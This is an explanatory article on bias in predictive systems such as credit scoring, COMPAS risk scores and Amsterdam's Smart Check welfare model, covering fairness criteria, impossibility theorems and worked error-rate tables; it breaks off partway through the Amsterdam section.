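# Preventing bias in predictive systems: conflicting fairness criteria, side effects of corrections, and audits before use

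## What bias in a predictive system is, and what preventing it would mean

A predictive system is a model that an organisation uses to make or guide a decision by estimating an unknown fact or a future outcome about a person. Banks use such systems when deciding whom to lend to, courts when deciding whom to release before trial, employers when sorting applications, and welfare offices when choosing whose claim to investigate. For most of these models, a computer looks for patterns in past cases that link what an organisation knew about people to what happened to them later, then applies the patterns to people whose outcomes are still unknown.

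Journalists, researchers and regulators have found many predictive systems that treat people unequally by race, sex, age or nationality. Characteristics like these, on which law or policy restricts discrimination, are called protected attributes. The problem is usually called "bias", a term that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe as overloaded in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. They write that in the popular press it has come to mean that a model's performance differs, without justification, across disadvantaged groups. In statistics, it means that an estimate is systematically too high or too low.

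An organisation can correct bias each time somebody finds it. It is harder to say whether a general method could prevent bias, and the answer depends largely on how the bias enters the system.

### From past records to a decision

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It starts with records of its past loans and chooses a target, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict, such as a payment ninety days late within two years. It also chooses inputs, such as income, debts and repayment history. The trained model turns an applicant's inputs into a score, for example a 30 per cent chance of default. The lender sets a threshold and flags applicants who score above it as too risky. It then decides whether to refuse each applicant, approve the loan, or approve it at a higher interest rate.

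Bias can start in the records, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. If loan officers used to turn down most applicants from one district, the records contain few outcomes from that district, and those few come from people unusual enough to have been approved. The missing outcomes also affect later checks of the system. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, a fairness figure calculated on accepted applicants misses any disparity among the rejected ones. A second model can guess the missing outcomes, but then the check is only as good as the guesses. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, partly got around this by looking at whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on their other debts, such as car loans.

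Records are also incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have, at least historically, relied more on informal loans, and a bank's files do not include those repayments. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) estimates that 2.7 per cent of US adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020, and that another 9.8 per cent had a record too old or too thin to score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that published these figures, had earlier estimated that 11 per cent of adults had no record in 2010. It corrected that figure to 5.8 per cent because the original data lacked some kinds of credit record.

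The outcome a model is trained to predict can be poorly chosen. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that Earnest Operations, a private student-loan company, built its model for new student loans wholly or partly to reproduce its earlier decisions on refinancing applications, in which underwriters had used a good deal of personal discretion. A model built that way predicts what the underwriters would have decided rather than who will repay. Earnest denied all the allegations.

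Ordinary validation cannot catch this kind of fault. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, it checks how well a model predicts the recorded outcome, not whether that outcome measures what matters. Researchers sometimes knowingly use a substitute for the outcome they care about. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) used bank account ownership as the target for African applicants because the available data on defaults were not detailed enough for a fairness analysis. It warns against assuming that gaps in default would be the same size as the gaps it measured, since a villager may have no account for lack of a nearby branch.

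The danger in the inputs is the proxy, which carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing score included the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan default associated with the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General's Office, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points. Most proxies are harder to spot. Dozens of inputs, each only faintly related to race or sex, can together identify a person's race or sex quite accurately, so deleting the protected attribute from the data may change very little.

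A model can also be less reliable for a group that supplies too few training examples. Suresh and Guttag write in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) that this will probably happen to a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, even if the sample is perfectly random. Blattner and Nelson studied US credit data from a panel of 50 million consumers. They found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, on a standard measure of how reliably a score ranks defaulters above people who repay. Neither training separate models for each group nor giving these applicants extra weight narrowed the difference much. Much of it arose because their credit files had fewer loans, shorter histories and less variety. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation of the mortgage market,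 equally precise scores would have cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

By contrast, *Credit Scores* (2024) finds that a machine-learning score would rate young, low-income and minority consumers more favourably than the scores now in wide use. Both findings can be true, since a new model can raise a group's average rating and still sort its members badly.

A threshold sets how many good borrowers the lender will turn away to avoid one bad one, and a single threshold applied to everyone can exclude far more of one group than of another. The people and rules around the model can also introduce bias. Until 2018, by the Attorney General's account, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations, and one manual adjustment could move an application over the threshold. Until June 2023, under a separate rule, Earnest refused anyone without at least a green card before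 assessing their ability to repay.

Finally, the applicants may change. Distribution shift is a difference between the people or conditions developers built a model on and those it is used on. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data from Boston may poorly describe Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. A lender has the same problem if it built its score on customers who walked into branches and then launches a phone app.

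### Counting errors in two groups

To measure any of this, one has to count errors group by group. Suppose the lender runs a trial. It grants loans to 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B whatever their scores, so that it learns every outcome. The score takes only two values, a 60 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of default, and the threshold is 50 per cent. A "positive" here is a flag for default, which is bad news for the applicant. (In hiring, where the flag means an interview, it is good news.)

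| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and defaulted (true positives) | 12 | 15 |
| Flagged but repaid (false positives) | 8 | 15 |
| Not flagged but defaulted (false negatives) | 8 | 10 |
| Not flagged and repaid (true negatives) | 72 | 60 |

All the common measures come from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | defaulters ÷ whole group | 20% | 25% |
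| Selection rate | flagged ÷ whole group | 20% | 30% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all who repaid | 8/80 = 10% | 15/75 = 20% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ all who defaulted | 8/20 = 40% | 10/25 = 40% |
| False discovery rate | false positives ÷ all flagged | 8/20 = 40% | 15/30 = 50% |
| False positive share | false positives ÷ whole group | 8% | 15% |
| Defaults among those scored 60% | true positives ÷ all flagged | 60% | 50% |
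| Defaults among those scored 10% | false negatives ÷ all not flagged | 10% | 14% |

The error rate depends on the denominator. The fifteen people wrongly flagged in Group B are 20 per cent of those who repaid, 50 per cent of those flagged and 15 per cent of the whole group.

Fairness criteria require some of these figures to match across groups. Equal selection rates, also called demographic or statistical parity, would require the lender to flag the same share of each group, but here it flags 20 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other. Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. This score has equal false negative rates but unequal false positive rates. Calibration requires scores to match actual default rates within each group, so about 60 per cent of the people who receive a score of 60 per cent should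 default. The score is calibrated for Group A but not for Group B, where only half of those with the high score default.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Suppose ten of Group A's twenty flagged applicants are under 30, and nine of them default, compared with three of the ten older applicants. The 60 per cent score is then right for Group A's flagged applicants as a whole, but far too low for the younger ones and far too high for the older ones.

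### From a gap to discrimination

The false positive rate is 10% in Group A (8 of 80 people) and 20% in Group B (15 of 75). These figures can't establish whether the lender is discriminating, partly because the gap could be due to chance. If the true rates were identical, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in twelve. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, such a gap would almost never arise by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare single figures against a fixed limit raise false alarms about small groups and overlook real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when they divide people by race, sex and age together, because each group is smaller.

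A gap between groups that is too large to be due to chance may come from an input that is legitimately relevant to the decision or from a proxy for group membership, and the totals look the same in both cases. A lender may also be biased even when there is no gap. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel. A lender that discourages one group from applying can also show equal results among those who do apply.

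A prediction can also be accurate and still unfair. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, where the data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data accurately describe a world that is objectionable. Perfect records might show that a group defaults more often because employers have long kept its members out of well-paid work. A prediction based on those records would be correct, but whether to charge those people more for credit is a question of justice, which cannot be settled by collecting more data. Societies sometimes decide such questions by setting accurate data aside. US credit reports, for example, drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, more because of how a person deserves to be judged than for the sake of accuracy.

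In the United States, the legal meaning of a gap between groups is in dispute. Under an "effects test", also called disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, without any intent to discriminate. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised such a test since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB amended those provisions in April 2026 in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that the rule removes every reference to the test and that courts may not accept the change. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued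 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Mortgage lenders are asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The same approval figures may therefore be evidence of a violation under one rule and not under another.

### Patches and prevention

Debiasing means changing a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured gap between groups. An organisation applies a patch when it debiases a model, or drops an input or a rule, in response to a particular gap that someone has found. A patch has worked if the gap closes and stays closed without worsening results for any other group or on any other measure.

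Even that modest aim requires finding the cause of the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and performance improves. A colleague's model rates women as less suitable for jobs, so he also collects more records of women. This doesn't help, because his model is trained to predict ratings given by human assessors, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice.

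Systematic prevention would have to work without waiting for somebody to find each gap. One version is a design rule that developers follow every time, such as leaving out protected attributes, having experts check the target for each group, or building equal error rates into the training. Evidence for such a rule would come from systems in several fields that followed it and showed small gaps when outsiders measured them after launch. Evidence against it would be a system that followed the rule and still produced a large gap, or one where the gap only moved to another group or measure. If nobody follows a rule, we learn little about whether it works. For example, Earnest required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending policy, but the Attorney General's Office alleged that the company's compliance officer never received one.

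A more ambitious form of prevention would be a guarantee that covers groups nobody listed in advance. Multicalibration is the leading candidate because it can apply to a very large family of groups, few of which a designer would think to name. A mathematical proof is part of the evidence for such a guarantee, but the proof depends on assumptions. The guarantee would also have to hold on real data, with samples of realistic size, for groups the developers had not singled out. It would lose much of its value if it failed after a distribution shift, or if the target being predicted was itself unfair.

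Prevention can also mean requiring a system to pass a test before anyone uses it. A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system treats groups differently. It can take place before or after launch, but it can prevent the first harm only if it takes place before launch and has the power to stop or change the system. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a settlement in which Earnest agreed with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office to stop using the cohort default rate and the immigration rule. Earnest must also test its lending models every year and after "trigger events", which may include the creation or update of a model.

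It is harder to show that an audit worked than that a patch did, because harms that were prevented can't be counted. The best evidence would be that organisations changed or abandoned systems because of a test, and that later measurements found no serious gaps in the systems that passed. It is easier to recognise a failed audit, in which a system passes, goes into use, and turns out to have a gap that the auditors could have measured with the data they had.

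## COMPAS: two fairness tests that one risk score could not both pass

To set the pass mark for an audit, someone has to choose which figures must match across groups. In 2016, a news organisation and the American software company Northpointe chose different figures for the same risk score, and both calculated them correctly. The score came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a system that Northpointe sold to criminal justice agencies.

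In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. According to its article *Machine Bias*, 61 per cent of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compares the results by race, treating any score above 4 as a flag.

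| Result after two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the system was biased. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who were arrested again, it gave white defendants a low score far more often.

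Northpointe replied with the figures in the last row. According to Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the company held that flagged defendants should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and with COMPAS they roughly were. Statisticians call this likelihood the positive predictive value (PPV), which equals one minus the false discovery rate. Other critics of ProPublica, led by Anthony Flores, argued for calibration, which here means that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. The two tests can give different results, because among flagged defendants one group may have more 5s and the other more 10s. Chouldechova ran both tests on ProPublica's data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and that its PPV was similar for the two races at any cutoff of 4 or higher.

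Raising ProPublica's cutoff, which some critics thought was too low, did not remove the gap in error rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap either. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

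### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic connects the two sides' figures. Take a group with a base rate of *p*. The system misses some of the people who will have a new arrest, at the false negative rate (FNR), so the people it flags correctly make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it flags wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. To get the false positive rate (FPR), divide by 1 − *p*, the share of the group with no new arrest:

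FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 120 |
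| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Although a flag is equally reliable in both groups, the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with more arrests. That group has more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones, because the ratio between them is the same in both groups. It also has fewer people without an arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

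Equalising false positive rates requires a trade-off. A designer could keep the PPV at 60 per cent and flag far fewer people in the group with the higher base rate. But lowering that group's false positive rate to 17 per cent this way would mean missing about 74 per cent of its members who go on to have a new arrest. Chouldechova calculated that the equivalent change in Broward County would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 per cent to around 70 per cent.

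The designer could instead let the PPV differ. If both groups had error rates of 40 per cent, a flag would be right 60 per cent of the time in one group and 39 per cent in the other, and a judge who knew this would have reason to take flags in the second group less seriously. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases. An organisation could do it by setting a different cutoff for each group. In the Broward data, even a small difference in PPV would allow many more combinations of error rates.

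### Why any two of the three criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. The last two are a version of equal error rates. No scoring method, whether human judgement or software, can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

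A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. That average is also *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, so *p* × (1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × *x*. If one group has a base rate of 50 per cent, *x* must equal 1 − *y*. If the other has a base rate of 30 per cent, *x* must equal three-sevenths of 1 − *y*. Both can be true only if prediction is perfect, so that everyone without the outcome scores 0 (*x* = 0) and everyone with it scores 1 (*y* = 1).

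Neither exception helps a designer much. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all the conditions, but that score can't distinguish one person from another. Outcomes like reoffending can't be predicted perfectly. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that even when a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists, no learning method can reliably avoid gaps between groups with limited data.

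*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three criteria: calibration, equal error rates and equal selection rates. The proof counts error rates or selection rates as equal only if they match at every possible threshold.

A calibrated score can flag equal shares of two groups at every threshold only if the groups have the same base rate. Equal shares at every threshold would give the groups the same average score, and a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. At a single threshold, a calibrated score can still happen to flag equal shares of both groups even if their base rates differ.

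Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates when groups have different base rates. If a rule flags 60 per cent of people who have the outcome and 20 per cent of people who don't in both groups, it will flag 40 per cent of a group with a 50 per cent base rate but only 32 per cent of a group with a 30 per cent base rate. The selection rates can match only if the rule flags people with and without the outcome equally often, which makes it no better than random selection.

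Equal selection rates played little part in the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova considers them suitable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Matsui Smola and Smola trace the conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and found that they could not all hold at once. Their main theorem is that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a system as fair.

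### Base rates made of arrests

The conflict between the two tests depends on the groups having different base rates. In Broward County these were 51 and 39 per cent, but they are rates of arrest. Chouldechova notes that, in the latest FBI figures at the time, police had cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending probably did. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, every figure in the dispute may be misleading.

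The effect could be large. Suppose that 60 per cent of each group reoffends, and that police arrest five out of six offenders in one group and half of them in the other. The records will show base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, as in the worked example. A score calibrated to those records would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Many of the "false positives" in the other group would be people who reoffended but were not arrested.

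The theorems still apply to predictions of arrest, but the Broward records can't show whether COMPAS was fair as a predictor of crime. This problem affects Northpointe's figures as much as ProPublica's. In some fields an organisation can switch to a better target, but there is no complete record of who commits crimes.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year sample exaggerated the share of people who reoffended. Correcting the mistake using the dates when defendants were scored lowers that share from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The mistake affects PPV but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

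### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Another option is to reject one of the criteria. The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the argument for equal error rates as a principle of horizontal equity, under which if two people have the same outcome, neither should get a worse score because of their group. Chouldechova showed how to measure the harm when a flag brings punishment. Suppose judges give flagged defendants the maximum sentence in a range and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the width of the range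 multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward error rates and a range one year wide, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness does not require equal error rates. He thinks calibration within groups is the only common statistical criterion that could be a requirement. In his thought experiment, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each label as its score and predicts heads if the number is above 50 per cent. It uses the best available evidence and does not use the room assignments, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

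Its error rates can still differ between the rooms. Suppose Room A has 50 coins labelled 80 per cent and 50 labelled 20 per cent, while Room B has 50 labelled 60 per cent and 50 labelled 40 per cent. If the coins land heads as often as labelled, each room will get 50 heads and 50 tails. In Room A, the predictor wrongly forecasts heads for 10 of the 50 coins that land tails, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In Room B, it does so for 20 of the 50, or 40 per cent. The scores are calibrated in both rooms and the base rates are equal, but the error rates differ because Room B's coins are harder to predict.

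If this predictor is fair, equal error rates can't be necessary for fairness. Calibration isn't sufficient for fairness either, and Hedden does not claim it is. A lender could be perfectly calibrated by assigning every applicant their group's average default rate, while ignoring everything that separates careful borrowers from reckless ones. Hedden also allows that people may use a fair prediction unjustly, or that the society that created the risks may be unjust.

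Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the coin example is too unlike ordinary prediction. The label on a coin is evidence about that coin alone, whereas a system like COMPAS predicts a person's behavior from data about similar people. They argue that a fairness criterion that is unnecessary for the coins could still be necessary when evidence about a group determines how an individual is treated.

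Another difference is that nobody chooses how a coin lands. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to follow a rule, knowing that a system will later classify them. Their incentive to comply depends on how much complying improves their chance of a favourable decision, which depends on the system's error rates. If those rates differ between groups, complying can benefit members of one group more than members of the other. This is a reason to equalise error rates that doesn't apply in Hedden's rooms.

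Hedden's example also assumes that the coins' labels are accurate. COMPAS scores are estimates checked against arrests, and nobody knows whether they predict crime equally accurately in both groups. His argument therefore can't show that a particular system is fair, because the gap between groups might come from bad data rather than from risks that are harder to predict.

### How close is close enough

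The theorems are about exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked how much changes if false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV only have to be close. They divided each measure into steps of one percentage point and used a computer to count the combinations that were arithmetically possible. Exact equality was possible only for groups with equal base rates, but when they allowed differences of up to five points, there were many possible combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. They say that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points in practice.

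Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The two findings are compatible because, with a tolerance of five points, the groups' base rates can differ quite a lot and still count as "nearly equal".

How much this helps depends on how accurate the flags are. In the earlier example, the two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. If flags are right 65 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, the system can keep all three gaps within five points only by missing about three-quarters of the people in the first group who will have a new arrest. If flags are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time, the false positive rates stay within five points of each other even when the system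 catches everyone who will have a new arrest.

COMPAS was much closer to the less accurate case, although the base rates in Broward County were only 12 points apart. With the figures for white defendants unchanged, all three measures would be within five points of those figures if Black defendants had a PPV of 64 per cent, a false negative rate of 52.5 per cent and a false positive rate of 28 per cent. The system would then wrongly flag about 300 fewer Black defendants and miss about 470 more who went on to have a new arrest. These rates are arithmetically possible, but COMPAS may not have been able to sort defendants well enough to achieve them.

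Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data have the same limitation. They took 16 prediction tasks from five datasets and looked for sets of people that a system could flag while meeting the fairness limits, with 30 per cent of flags wrong. For men and women in US employment data, with base rates of 49 and 44 per cent, they found suitable sets of every size. For urban and rural pupils taking a German test in Ukraine, with base rates of 9 and 27 per cent, they found none. They also found none for boys and girls taking the Ukrainian test, although those base rates were only about six points apart. Both rates were low, and the criteria are easier to satisfy when base rates are near 50 per cent.

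However, the program that searched for these sets was given everyone's outcome in advance. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set exists, so does a model that would select it, since a function could look up each person by their row in the data. A real system has to select people before their outcomes occur. The experiments therefore show that an approximately fair selection is mathematically possible, but not that a trained model would find it.

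Adding more groups makes the task harder. If an organisation divides people by race and sex together, the largest difference in base rates between groups will be at least as big as for race or sex alone, and usually bigger.

### Calibrated scores with equal errors in the decision

A system like COMPAS produces both a score and a decision about whom to flag. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the scores can be calibrated while the flags have equal error rates. Flags can come from calibrated scores and a single threshold if, in every group, the outcome rate is at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among everyone else. These outcome rates can differ between groups, which leaves room to equalise the error rates.

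Here is how it could work with a threshold of 50 per cent for the two groups of 1,000.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 400 | 560 |
| Score given to flagged people | 75% | 56% |
| Score given to everyone else | 33% | 18% |

Both groups have a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the threshold is the same for everyone.

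Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the Broward County data, with a threshold of 54 per cent. The method removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. It works only if the original predictions are accurate enough for both groups, and better data make it possible in more cases.

The method would not have satisfied Northpointe's test, because flags are no longer equally accurate in each group. In the example, they are right 75 per cent of the time in one group and 56 per cent in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also still holds. Among people with no new arrest, the average score is 42 per cent in one group and 25 per cent in the other, which matters if a judge looks at the score as well as the flag. The method also has to change some scores at random, so two defendants with identical records could receive different scores.

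In a second test, Reich and Vijaykumar used US survey data to simulate a lender that predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Using the most accurate score, the lender approved 80 per cent of creditworthy people with more education and 66 per cent of those with less. Their method brought both figures to 73 per cent and raised the lender's losses by about 3 per cent. Leaving out sensitive information, a common alternative, reduced the approval rates for creditworthy people to 60 and 52 per cent and raised losses by 14 per cent.

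### A fixed total of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin worked out how large the remaining gaps must be. Their result applies to any score for a yes-or-no outcome that is calibrated across the whole population, even if not within each group. They add up the gaps between groups in calibration and in average score among people with the same outcome, giving more weight to scores and outcomes where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. The total always equals the score's mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, multiplied by a number that depends only on the population. That number is one group's share of all the people with the outcome minus its share of all the people without it.

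In the two groups of 1,000, the group with the higher base rate makes up 62.5 per cent of the people with a new arrest (500 of 800) and about 42 per cent of those without one (500 of 1,200). No change to the model will alter this 21-point difference. A designer can reduce the total unfairness only by making the predictions more accurate. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. The scores in the example above were calibrated within each group, so all of the unfairness appeared as differences in average score.

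Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. As they gave their models more inputs, accuracy improved and the total of the fairness gaps fell. Debiasing methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase both another kind and the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small. The result also covers only two groups at a time, and it can't be used to judge which kind of unfairness is worse.

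### When people respond to the rule

So far the base rates have been fixed, but in Penn and Patty's model they depend on what people choose to do. Complying with a rule is harder for some people than for others, and people comply if the benefit outweighs the burden. The benefit is the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much compliance raises the chance of getting one. An institution could first equalise the error rates, then increase the rewards or penalties for the group whose members find it harder to comply, until both groups comply at the same rate. The base rates would then be equal, so equal error rates would no longer conflict with equal PPV.

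Penn and Patty prove that, in their model, some combination of rewards and penalties always achieves this. Usually, the same decision must then have different consequences for different groups, as when a fine depends on income. The consequences can be the same for everyone only if both groups would comply equally at some level of incentive. No such level exists if compliance is more burdensome throughout one group.

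The model suits ongoing choices, such as whether to pay tax or report income honestly. Penn and Patty exclude behaviour that cannot respond to incentives, including past criminal history. Using the idea in a place like Broward County would also require different penalties for Black and white defendants with the same classification, which is more directly unequal treatment than a gap in error rates.

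## Amsterdam's welfare check: a correction that reversed the bias

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a measure of fairness that neither side in the COMPAS dispute had used. It tested a predictive system against that measure, found that the system treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch ones, and corrected it. When the city began using the corrected system on live applications, the system treated Dutch applicants worse than non-Dutch ones.

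In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for welfare benefits and can send a doubtful one to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, which may delay the benefits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article is an account of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

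The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The Dutch national government had used a similar system to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the resulting scandal in 2021.

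Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave the reporters totals for each group. Most of the figures below come from the resulting analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

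### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each input raised or lowered the score. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

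Employees, not the algorithm, would decide what happened to a flagged application. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check whether the application merited investigation, another would investigate it, and someone from a different department would decide on the benefit.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that its staff had interpreted this label subjectively. If they had been readier to find fault with one group, the model would learn to do the same. The examples were also unrepresentative of the people the model would assess. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", because someone had already picked them out as suspicious, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about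 7 per cent of beneficiaries.

### Spreading the burden of wrong flags

City officials wanted the harm from unjustified investigations to be spread equally across groups, so they set out to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that is wrongly flagged. They considered the false discovery rate, the measure behind Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, but thought it reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

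In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results, except for the last two rows, which are derived from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
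| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% |
| False negative rate (implied) | 56% | 41% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that did not merit investigation. For Dutch applicants, this was 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53 per cent, so the base rate, the share that did merit investigation, was 47 per cent.

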